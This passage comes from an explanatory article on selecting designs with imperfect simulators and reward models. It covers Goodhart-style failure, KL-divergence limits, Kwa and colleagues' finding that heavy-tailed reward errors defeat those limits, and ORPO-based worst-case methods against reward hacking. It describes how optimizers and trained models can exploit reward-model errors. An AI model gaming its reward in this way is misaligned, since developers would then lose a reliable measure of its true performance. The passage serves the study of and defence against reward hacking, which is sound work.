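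Agreement is weaker evidence after a search than in any of these cases, because the optimizer selects for it. In the counting example, the three simulators accept every good design and one in a thousand of the others. For a design drawn at random, their agreement changes the odds that it is good from 99 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour. But if an optimizer keeps altering a bad design until all three simulators accept it, agreement is about as likely for a bad design as for a good one, and the odds hardly change. So Wimsatt's condition has to hold for the designs the search produces, not just for typical ones.

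### Limiting the search, the region and the worst case

The simplest precaution is to try fewer designs. If the designs are random draws from a familiar population and a share p of them are exploits, the chance that K draws include one is at most K·p. With one exploit in a million, 10,000 draws carry a risk of 1 per cent and 100 draws a risk of 0.01 per cent. When the errors are well behaved, though, trying fewer designs means settling for a worse one. The bound also doesn't apply to an optimizer that uses each result to find a higher-scoring design, which may need only a few hundred evaluations to reach an exploit that is one in a trillion.

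Developers of language models limit how far an optimizer can search from the original model by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the original during training. This divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. Picking the best of 10,000 random outputs corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.2.

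Kwa and colleagues prove that such a limit can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed. With the 1/x³ errors above, a model could produce outputs with errors above 10,000 one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by more than 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 requires a KL divergence of 50. The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

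Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences from a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. They also used an optimizer to find text with an unusually high reward, but the chat model was very unlikely to write it. Producing that text 1 per cent of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by about 0.02. They could search only a small part of the possible text, so worse outliers may exist. Capping the score would prevent the failure but can introduce another. In their example, a trading program with a capped reward has no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

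A different approach restricts the search to designs like those already tested. ORPO, a reinforcement learning method that Laidlaw and colleagues published in 2025, starts from a trusted reference controller and penalizes a new one for visiting situations that the reference rarely visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on ORPO by optimizing performance under the worst true reward that is consistent with what the engineer knows.

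Their argument carries over to designs. Put the simulator score P and the true quality Q on scales where both average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1 over a reference set, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

Q = r·P + √(1 − r²)·Z,

where Z is the part of quality unrelated to the score. The engineer knows nothing about Z except that it averages 0, has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with P. Let L(x) be how many times more likely the search is to select design x than a random draw from the reference set is. Write χ² for the variance of L over that set, and m for the average score of the selected designs. The average of Z over the selected designs equals the covariance of L and Z. The part of L that varies in line with P contributes nothing to it, so in the worst case it is −√(χ² − m²). The selected designs therefore have an average true quality of at least

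r·m − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − m²).

If the search keeps the top 1/k of the reference set, L is k for those designs and 0 for the others, so χ² = k − 1. For normally distributed scores, this gives the correlation above which the selected designs are certain to be better than average:

| Designs kept | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| Best half | 0.60 |
| Best tenth | 0.81 |
| Best hundredth | 0.96 |
| Best 1 in 10,000 | 0.9992 |

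Suppose true quality varies as much as a single simulator's error. One simulator's score then has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. If the simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging unlimited simulators raises this to 0.82, which is just enough to guarantee any gain from keeping the best tenth of designs. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average reaches 0.95, which is enough for keeping about the best one in 70. For the best one in 10,000, the error the simulators share must have a standard deviation below 4 per cent of true quality's.

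These thresholds are strict because they allow for the worst case, in which the errors lie exactly where the search selects. In the first section's more favourable search of 10,000 designs, where quality and error were normal and independent, a correlation of 0.71 was enough to find a design with a true quality of 2.72. How much independence an engineer needs therefore depends mainly on which case their search more closely resembles. Random candidates scored by simulators with unrelated flaws are closer to the favourable case, while a long directed search against related simulators is closer to the worst case.

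Liu and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. The method's controllers had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case advantage is expected because the method optimizes that measure. In the language-model task, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference and did worse than the new method in the worst case.

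ORPO's weakness came partly from the original version training the neural network that estimates L too little, so its controllers still visited situations that the reference never did. Longer training reduced this considerably. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when the assumption held, but lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

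The method needs a value for r, but there is no established way to choose one. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing. An engineer with physical tests of the reference designs could estimate r directly, but the estimate would hold only for designs that the reference set covers. For a design outside that set, L is infinite and there is no guarantee, however high the correlation was on the designs already tested.
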